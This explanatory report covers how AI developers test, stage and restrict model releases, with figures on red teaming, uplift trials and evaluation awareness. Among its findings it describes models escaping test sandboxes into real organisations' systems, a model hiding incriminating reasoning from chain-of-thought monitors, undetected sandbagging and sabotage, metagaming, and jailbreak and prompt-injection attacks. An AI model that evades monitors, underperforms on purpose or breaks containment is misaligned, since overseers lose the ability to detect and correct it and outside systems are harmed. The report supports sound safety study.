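# Pre-deployment testing, staged release and published safety commitments at large and small AI developers

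## How an AI model reaches its users, and who builds it

A modern AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a company sets by training on text and other data. One model can draft contracts, write software and explain laboratory methods, and the company that trained it learns what it can do largely by trying it out. Some of these abilities could do serious harm if misused, and developers use three practices to limit that harm. They run pre-deployment evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards meant to inform the decision to release it. They release models in stages, deciding at each stage whether to widen access, hold it where it is or withdraw the model. They also publish commitments, usually in a safety framework, a document explaining how the developer will assess and limit severe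 risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

The practices took shape at a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them. Many other companies now build or adapt models with far less money, and governments have begun to write parts of the practices into law. What a company can do depends a good deal on which steps it controls in bringing a model to the public.

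### One model's path in 2026

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, left an unusually full record of one such path in the first half of 2026. The path began with training, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes in two parts. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on how it tested the model and what it found. In pretraining, the model learned from public web text, public and private datasets, and text that other models had generated. In post-training, Anthropic shaped the result into an assistant with the behaviour it wanted. Some testing starts during training. Anthropic took snapshots of the model at this stage and also had a "helpful only" version without safeguards, the measures that keep a model from causing harm in use, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring. Testers can use that version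 to see what the model can do without them.

A developer's own staff are normally a model's first users. This internal deployment carries its own risks because the model works inside the company's systems. When Anthropic saw early signs of a large jump in one model's ability, it was worried enough to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. The review checked for behaviour the developers did not intend, to give some assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. The first early version passed and went to staff on 24 February.

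Internal use also serves as a test, sometimes a better one than those before it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks had exposed failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

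Anthropic next gave Mythos Preview to a small group of outsiders. In the company's tests, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. External testers, including government organisations, examined it for cyber risk, loss of control, harmful manipulation and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to vetted partner organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) puts the number of partners at about 150.

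Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to the existing partners. It described the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. This model was newer than the April preview the partners had been trying out, and comparable or somewhat stronger in most uses. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had gone in under three months from judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient to judging that its new ones were.

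The testing before this step therefore focused largely on the safeguards. It relied on red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of requests. Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

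Three days after the launch, the US government, citing national security, barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos or Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Access then returned in much the same order as before. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July.

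Testing took place at every step of this path, and the steps together made up the staged release. Anthropic's published safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to publish an account of how a significantly more capable model changed its earlier risk assessment, which it did in the system card. But Anthropic added in a footnote that the policy had not required it to keep Mythos Preview from the public. The company made that decision, the most cautious on the path, at its own discretion, so the framework alone would have been a poor guide to what it did.

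Other frontier developers divide a model's path to its users into similar stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three. During research, the company contains a model in sandboxes (computing environments cut off from other systems). During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. During external deployment, its concern becomes misuse and misalignment at scale.

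### Models, products and weights

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are different products built on the same model. The model is the trained set of weights. The product is what a customer uses, which includes the weights, safeguards, account rules, a price and often a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps. In Fable 5, Anthropic placed separate AI systems, called classifiers, in front of the model. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, or most requests about biology and chemistry, an older and less capable model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data. Mythos 5 came without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a third product from the same weights, for selected life scientists, that would keep the cyber safeguards and drop the biological ones.

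A test result is not enough to call a model safe or dangerous without knowing which safeguards were switched on and who had access. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, though nobody in those tests was trying to get around the classifiers. Anthropic considered the same weights, sold as Mythos 5, to have the strongest cyber capabilities of any model in the world.

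How a model reaches its users also determines whether its developer can restrict or withdraw it after release. Most frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control, and users send requests through an app or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which other companies' software can call the model). The developer can then watch for abuse, tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) illustrates how quickly a developer can withdraw a model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

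Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them on their own machines, so the developer cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them, or stop someone from training the safeguards away. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the choice between an API and open release among the decisions that need more care as models become more capable.

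But open release has serious defenders. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Nick Clegg, then at Meta, arguing that wide access to the technology advances innovation and brings value to the most people. Meta had just released its Llama 3 model openly, along with safety tools for developers building on it, though those tools help only where developers choose to use them. Keeping a model on its developer's servers does not fully contain its abilities either. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts at distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers, and thieves may steal the weights.

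### Four kinds of developer

The word "developer" covers companies in very different positions. For the purposes of safety the useful question is what each one controls.

A frontier developer such as Anthropic controls nearly everything about its models, including the training data, the training run, the weights, the safeguards, the terms of use and the decision to withdraw a model. It can test a model, or halt its development or release, at any stage.

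A regional developer builds or adapts models mainly for one country, region or language group. One that trains its own models, as the South Korean internet company Naver does, faces the same decisions as a frontier developer, usually with fewer people and less computing power. Naver and G42 of Abu Dhabi have published safety frameworks. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists both in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

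Other companies fine-tune another developer's openly released model, which means training it further on new data. ELYZA, a Tokyo company, did this in 2024 when it adapted Meta's Llama 3 for Japanese. Such a company controls the added training and the release of the result, but not the original training data or the original developer's tests. Those tests cover the model before fine-tuning, which can change its behaviour, including its safeguards. The UK government suggested in 2023 that fine-tuning could call for a new risk assessment.

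Then there are companies that build a product on a model running on another firm's servers. Tata Consultancy Services, the Indian IT company, has agreed with Anthropic to build Claude-powered products for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector. Such a company decides what instructions the model receives, which data and tools it can reach, and which customers may use it. It never holds the weights. It cannot retrain the model on its own authority, and it loses the service if the host withdraws it, as every business that had built on Fable 5 found out on 12 June. (Anthropic's other models stayed available.)

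A company can be in several of these positions at once, for instance by fine-tuning a small open model for one task and renting a frontier model for another.

None of this corresponds neatly to a company's size, partly because size can mean headcount, revenue, computing power or the capability of the company's best model, and these measures rank companies differently. Tata Consultancy Services, which is giving Claude to 50,000 of its employees, is very large by headcount but has less control over Claude than a start-up has over a model it trained itself. Market value is another measure, and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove. When the UK government first set out safety practices for the industry, it used capability as its criterion because it considered capability the main driver of risk, and it addressed "a very small number" of organisations. Legislators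 have since used other criteria.

### From voluntary promises to law

Staged release is an older practice than publishing safety frameworks. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in steps in 2019, whereas METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, according to the version list in METR's *Published company policies*. In October the UK government, preparing to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies and issued an overview of nine kinds of practice that such policies might include. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, according to OpenAI (2025).

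The practice spread to more companies at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China.

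The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments. The companies undertook to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how they would keep risks below them;
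- follow explicit processes if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all;
- keep improving their ability to do these things;
- assign responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work;
- report publicly on how they carry it out, except where that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit;
- explain what part outsiders play in the process.

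The companies also agreed to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments cover testing and publication at length but do not ask for staged release. They are voluntary and set no penalty for companies that break them.

The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this definition excludes most of what a regional developer makes. A company such as Naver could sign in good faith and have no model to which the commitments strictly applied.

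Four more companies joined the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of the twenty as having published a framework by December 2025 and lists six that had not, namely 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Company size does not explain the pattern very well, since Magic, Naver and G42 had all published frameworks and IBM had not.

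By then, legislators were also calling for this kind of document. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. In the European Union, signatories to a code of practice under the AI Act are expected to define measurable risk tiers for their most capable models. OpenAI responded in May 2026 with a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match the Californian and European requirements. The company kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for internal practices that go beyond those requirements.

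A month later, the US government took Fable 5 offline with an order based on export controls rather than either law. According to Anthropic, the government's letter did not give specific details of the security concern. Anthropic complied. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said they should do so through a statutory process based on technical facts, and it did not think this order met that standard. Bove reported that after access was restored, the company said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release.

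## How developers test a model before release

A pre-deployment evaluation starts with a harm that worries the developer and ends with a decision about release. The developer builds tasks that stand in for the harm, tries to get the model's best performance on them, scores it and compares the score with a threshold. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds stronger safeguards and tests them before deciding who may use the model. Companies usually go through these steps more than once. If the safeguards are weak, the developer trains the model further and repeats some of the earlier tests on the new version.

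### Choosing the risks and the thresholds

No company can test for everything, and its results will not reveal a harm it left off its list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for closely tracking a dangerous ability only if it meets five conditions. The ability must have a plausible path to harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be a harm that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

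Three abilities meet these conditions: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. Some other worrying abilities are not on the list, partly because they don't meet the condition about measurement. OpenAI studies those separately, without High and Critical thresholds. One is sandbagging, in which a model does worse in a test than it would in real use.

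Californian and European rules cover a wider range of risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet them, and the risks it lists include harmful manipulation, loss of control, and single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. OpenAI is still working out how to assess manipulation, and it thinks monitoring after release addresses much of that risk better than testing beforehand. A model can therefore complete the whole process with little testing for manipulation.

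OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each ability it tracks. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help |
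| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

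These thresholds describe real-world events, and no test score is equivalent to any of them, so interpreting the scores leaves a lot of room for judgement.

### Tasks, elicitation and scores

Testers cannot ask a model to help build a real weapon, so they use proxies, which are safer tasks that require similar skills. For each proxy, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold.

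A proxy test loses its value if its answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. To avoid this, OpenAI's biology testers collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, according to Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, the model cannot simply reproduce an answer from its training data. Relying on unpublished results keeps the test small, so getting one more result right or wrong shifts the share of correct predictions by almost five percentage points.

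Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because it had too little time to reason, the wrong tools or a clumsy prompt. In its August updates to the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said that it tests abilities at maximum reasoning effort but tests everyday safety at the lowest setting it offers, because most use happens at that setting.

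OpenAI calls the maximum-effort result an "upper bound" on the model's abilities, which makes some sense because the score may well exceed what ordinary users get today. But in its governance framework, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, since people may later build better scaffolds or find better ways to prompt the same model. The lower bound is the safer assumption for a release decision, particularly if the developer cannot withdraw the model afterward.

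Sandbagging makes elicitation even harder. If testers suspect it, OpenAI's policy is to find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or else to use a cautiously high estimate of what the model could have scored.

Hacking tasks are the easiest to score because a program can check whether an attack worked. An expert or another AI model has to grade a plan for a biology experiment, and the grader's mistakes affect the score.

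OpenAI says a low score on some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. After a high score, the company looks at further evidence, such as red teaming by human experts, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is sensible, but it means a model's official rating may reflect the limits of the tests as much as the model's abilities.

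### Tests of dangerous abilities

In biology tests, the model answers questions, writes plans and does simulated laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the High and Critical thresholds, plus some that are only informational. Turner describes an exploratory test from the company Sequitur Research, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and design checks on its own work. The test measured how much of the workflow the model could carry out alone. Such a test shows whether the model can plan the work, but not whether a person following the plan would succeed in a real laboratory, where much depends on practical skill and the right materials.

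In cyber tests, developers place the model in a sandbox with flawed software and count how often it turns a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, across the company's internal suite of such tests. A high score may overstate what the model could do to a well-run organisation, because a sandboxed target usually has no security staff to notice and respond to an intrusion. But it can also understate the danger, because real attackers may have more time and better tools than the testers gave the model.

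To test AI research ability, evaluators give the model engineering problems with measurable results. METR (2026) examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on "verifiable tasks", whose outcomes a tester can check. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task that involves training a small language model quickly. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

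The word "verifiable" matters because much of research consists of choosing which question to work on and recognising a promising result, which are hard to score. Task scores also don't measure how much faster a company's research is going as a whole. METR needed internal data to estimate that. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the separate assessment, in which METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times, possibly by as much as three. OpenAI's most recent flagship has also reached a risk threshold in this area. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the model was rated High for AI self-improvement, Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biology and chemistry.

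### Trials with people

Uplift trials try to measure directly how much a model helps people, which the model's own test scores do not show. Participants use the model on a task that resembles a harmful one, and testers see how far they get. The most reliable trials also have a second group attempt the same task without the model.

Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz quotes its results from the system card. Participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Afterwards, 13 of 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than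 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model misjudged how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only superficially relevant.

The estimated time saved nearly doubled, but the plans remained poor. The comparisons are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they rely on the opinions of participants and graders, with no measurement of how people progressed without the model. And if 13 of the 16 people in a group agree, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 96%.

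Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the company's second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but he objected that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have changed that conclusion. He thinks these assessments come down to "vibes" once the data are in, and he is not convinced that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The objection is a good one, because naming the deciding score before the trial gives outsiders something to check and takes far less work than running the trial.

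### Tests of the model's own conduct

A model can do damage even without a malicious user, for instance by ignoring a restriction to finish a job. Tests of conduct put the model in situations where this might happen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, respects warnings and stays honest with users. One of the tests gives the model a broken search tool. Graders, often other AI models, then count the bad actions.

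Developers often report test results relative to an older model. Anthropic described misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 also had a lower tendency to escape its sandbox in controlled tests. Such comparisons show how behaviour changed between models, but not whether the older model was safe enough or how the new one behaves in situations that nobody thought to test. A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem called evaluation awareness.

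### Red teaming of safeguards

Once a model has crossed a threshold, much depends on whether its safeguards work. Developers usually layer these safeguards, training the model to refuse some requests and placing classifiers around it. Testers need to attack the layers both separately and together.

Testing a model with some safeguards turned off can reveal weaknesses that those safeguards hide. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation tested several versions of one OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards. With every safeguard on, the model refused all requests in a test about evading biological screening. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused. Testing only the fully safeguarded model would have missed this weakness in the model's own refusals. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and reported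 preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November it received updated versions, and the model refused every request even without the classifiers. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two ways of testing a model's refusals. A static test measures the share of a fixed set of hostile prompts that the model refuses. Other AI models write the prompts, and half come from an attacker that the model did not face in training, which helps to show whether it can resist unfamiliar attacks. In a multi-turn test, the attacker reads each answer and adapts. OpenAI then reports how often the model withstands a given number of attempts, counting a single unsafe answer as a failure. The multi-turn test is closer to what a determined person would do, but neither test can show whether the model would resist a technique that no tester has thought of.

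Safeguards that refuse too much also do harm, though less severe, so developers need to count the legitimate requests they block. Anthropic had to loosen Claude Fable 5's safeguards after launch. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology and toxicology.

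### Everyday harms

People harmed through a chatbot may have asked for advice about a medicine or been in distress, and most will have had nothing to do with weapons. Developers test for such harm with difficult conversations, many modelled on real use, and report the share of answers that comply with their safety policies.

OpenAI builds its main test set for unsafe responses around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. Some of the hardest cases involve self-harm and violence, where the model has to infer the user's intent from the whole conversation because no single message reveals it. A separate set checks whether the model follows stricter rules for users under 18 on topics such as eating disorders, age-restricted goods and emotional reliance. For mental health, OpenAI also tests the model in conversations with simulated users who respond to what it says.

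The results are useful for comparing models on the same test, but a 5% failure rate does not mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong, because the test cases are deliberately hard. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards, since it changes the questions and graders over time. Simulated conversations also cannot show how months of relying on a chatbot affect a lonely teenager. Scores can also be wrong. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had set up the original run incorrectly.

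### What a clean result allows

If a model safely handles all 300 independent requests in a test, the result suggests that it rarely fails on similar requests, not that it never fails.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that comes to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So a model that fails 1% of the time would still pass the whole test about once in 20 attempts. Statisticians take that as the conventional limit: with 95% confidence, the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For other sample sizes the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, hence the name "rule of three". (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3.)

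At a million conversations a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures. The true rate might be far lower, but the test cannot show that. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that trials are independent and resemble the use the developer wants to predict, conditions that most tests do not fully meet. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests are not independent, and may provide closer to ten trials' worth of information. Similarly, good results on polite questions in English are weak evidence about angry questions in Korean. The rule offers no assurance against a deliberate attacker, who does not pick requests at random and will keep using any that work.

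Running 300 trials is still useful for a small developer, because it will very probably reveal a fault that affects one conversation in 20. The chance of missing such a fault altogether is about two in ten million.

### GPT-6 Astra, from test results to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

The evidence for that rating included ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100%. However, the model might have seen some of the answers in training, and the benchmark could no longer distinguish it from an even stronger model. The testers therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, all disclosed between June and August. Astra got its own code to run far more often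 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. These results come from a special access arrangement, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance.

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development of any model rated Critical until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Astra's system card describes the controls OpenAI then applied. It encrypted saved copies of the model, restricted access to them, and monitored all work in which the model used tools, with staff on call to stop it. The model also had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and OpenAI restricted its use for a period before giving staff wider access. OpenAI paused any work that did not comply with these controls until it did.

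The tests of safeguards and conduct mostly showed improvement. One set measured resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack a model that reads it. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. Successful attacks fell by a factor of 18, to about 2,100 per million attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in about 330 attempts. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

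A less reassuring result was that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading this reasoning. Astra could underperform without detection when testers told it to, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke security and safety rules less often overall. The result still weakens the reassuring ones, because the monitors are one way the company would notice misconduct. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

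Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from different departments recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership, which is also responsible for revenue, has the final say and can approve or reject the recommendation. A safety and security committee of the board oversees the decision. Under its governance framework, the company also records in writing why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail.

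Because Astra had crossed OpenAI's highest threshold, the company released it with extra protection. OpenAI extended its internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model works with tools, which takes a good deal of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April, but it released its November model in two forms, as it had with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

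### When a test does the damage

Testing a model is often riskier than ordinary use. When testers look for dangerous abilities, they push the model to perform as well as it can, sometimes with its safeguards off. A failure to contain the model would then expose people and systems outside the test environment to its least restrained form.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cyber tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real organisation, a different one each time. Anthropic found these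 cases only because of OpenAI's accident, and it urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

The incidents also gave Anthropic information about its models that its planned tests had not, and led it to raise a risk rating. In September it assessed the catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour in its new models as low, up from very low, and explained that the disclosures had made it less certain.

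Any developer should therefore block live internet access during tests, even for modest models, because a model needs no hacking skill to send a form or post a message on someone's website. The block has to be in the network, since ignoring an instruction to stay offline is one of the faults a test may be looking for. If a task calls for a website, testers can put a copy inside the sandbox, though this makes the test less realistic. A company that uses someone else's test environment should check for itself that the environment is sealed, because all three of Anthropic's July cases involved a third-party environment.

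## How well test results predict behaviour after release

Test scores are often precise, but they only loosely predict how a model will behave after release. Changing the form of a question can move a score by almost 20 percentage points, and a model may behave better during a test because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI has compared some of its forecasts with how its models behaved after release. Most were right to within a factor of five, but one was off by a factor of 21.

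### The same questions in another form

Most safety benchmarks score a model's answers to direct questions, but many customers use the model inside a scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, first posted in March and revised in October, Gringras (2026) measured how much difference this makes. He tested six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a set of opinion questions for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with what the user seems to think. The fourth, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound alarming.

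The models answered directly and through three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the draft answer. The third, map-reduce, split each question into smaller tasks, had the model work on them separately and then combined the results.

Across 60,112 scored responses, 75.9% of direct answers were rated safe, compared with 75.1% of answers with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences fall within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. With map-reduce, 68.6% were rated safe, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14 than with direct answers.

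Much of that fall probably came from the test itself. When map-reduce split a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the model worked on the parts without seeing the choices. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Running these benchmarks through such a scaffold will still produce the lower score, but that doesn't mean the model has become less safe by the same amount.

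Gringras therefore ran a smaller experiment in which five models answered multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. The 220 questions included some from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
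| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so part of each gap may come from the scoring. Whatever the cause, the question format can change which model looks better. On the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 gave an independent answer 57.1% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 42.1% of the time. On the open-ended versions, Opus 4.6 scored higher, with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%.

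Averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test and that a single combined safety score is too unreliable to base a release decision on.

His results support this for the properties he measured, which did not include dangerous abilities. He had no data from real use, so he could not tell which format is closer to it. He built his test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was one of the models he tested, but the map-reduce loss was still 5.6 points when he left Opus out.

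### When a model recognises the test

Testers often cannot see whether a model has recognised a test, but they can try to find out in several ways. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used three of them at OpenAI on transcripts from GPT-5.2.

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to give a separate copy of it a finished transcript and ask whether the transcript came from a test or from ordinary use. The copy classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. This shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it noticed during the test.

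Another method is to search the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it is being tested. Such statements appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests and in about 0.02% of real conversations. The researchers also counted metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. This appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from the alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. OpenAI considers metagaming harmless in itself but a prerequisite for getting around monitoring.

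A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of test awareness in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behaviour tests, even where the model's text gave no hint of it. Counts of test awareness based on written reasoning are therefore best read as minimums.

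Recent OpenAI models have shown more awareness of being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its September release. According to OpenAI, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the figure for Astra was 50.6%. Mowshowitz (2026), citing the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness in November. He thinks it safe to assume that, without a change of course, later Astra models will always be aware they are being tested. The finding does not establish this, but testers would be prudent to plan for it.

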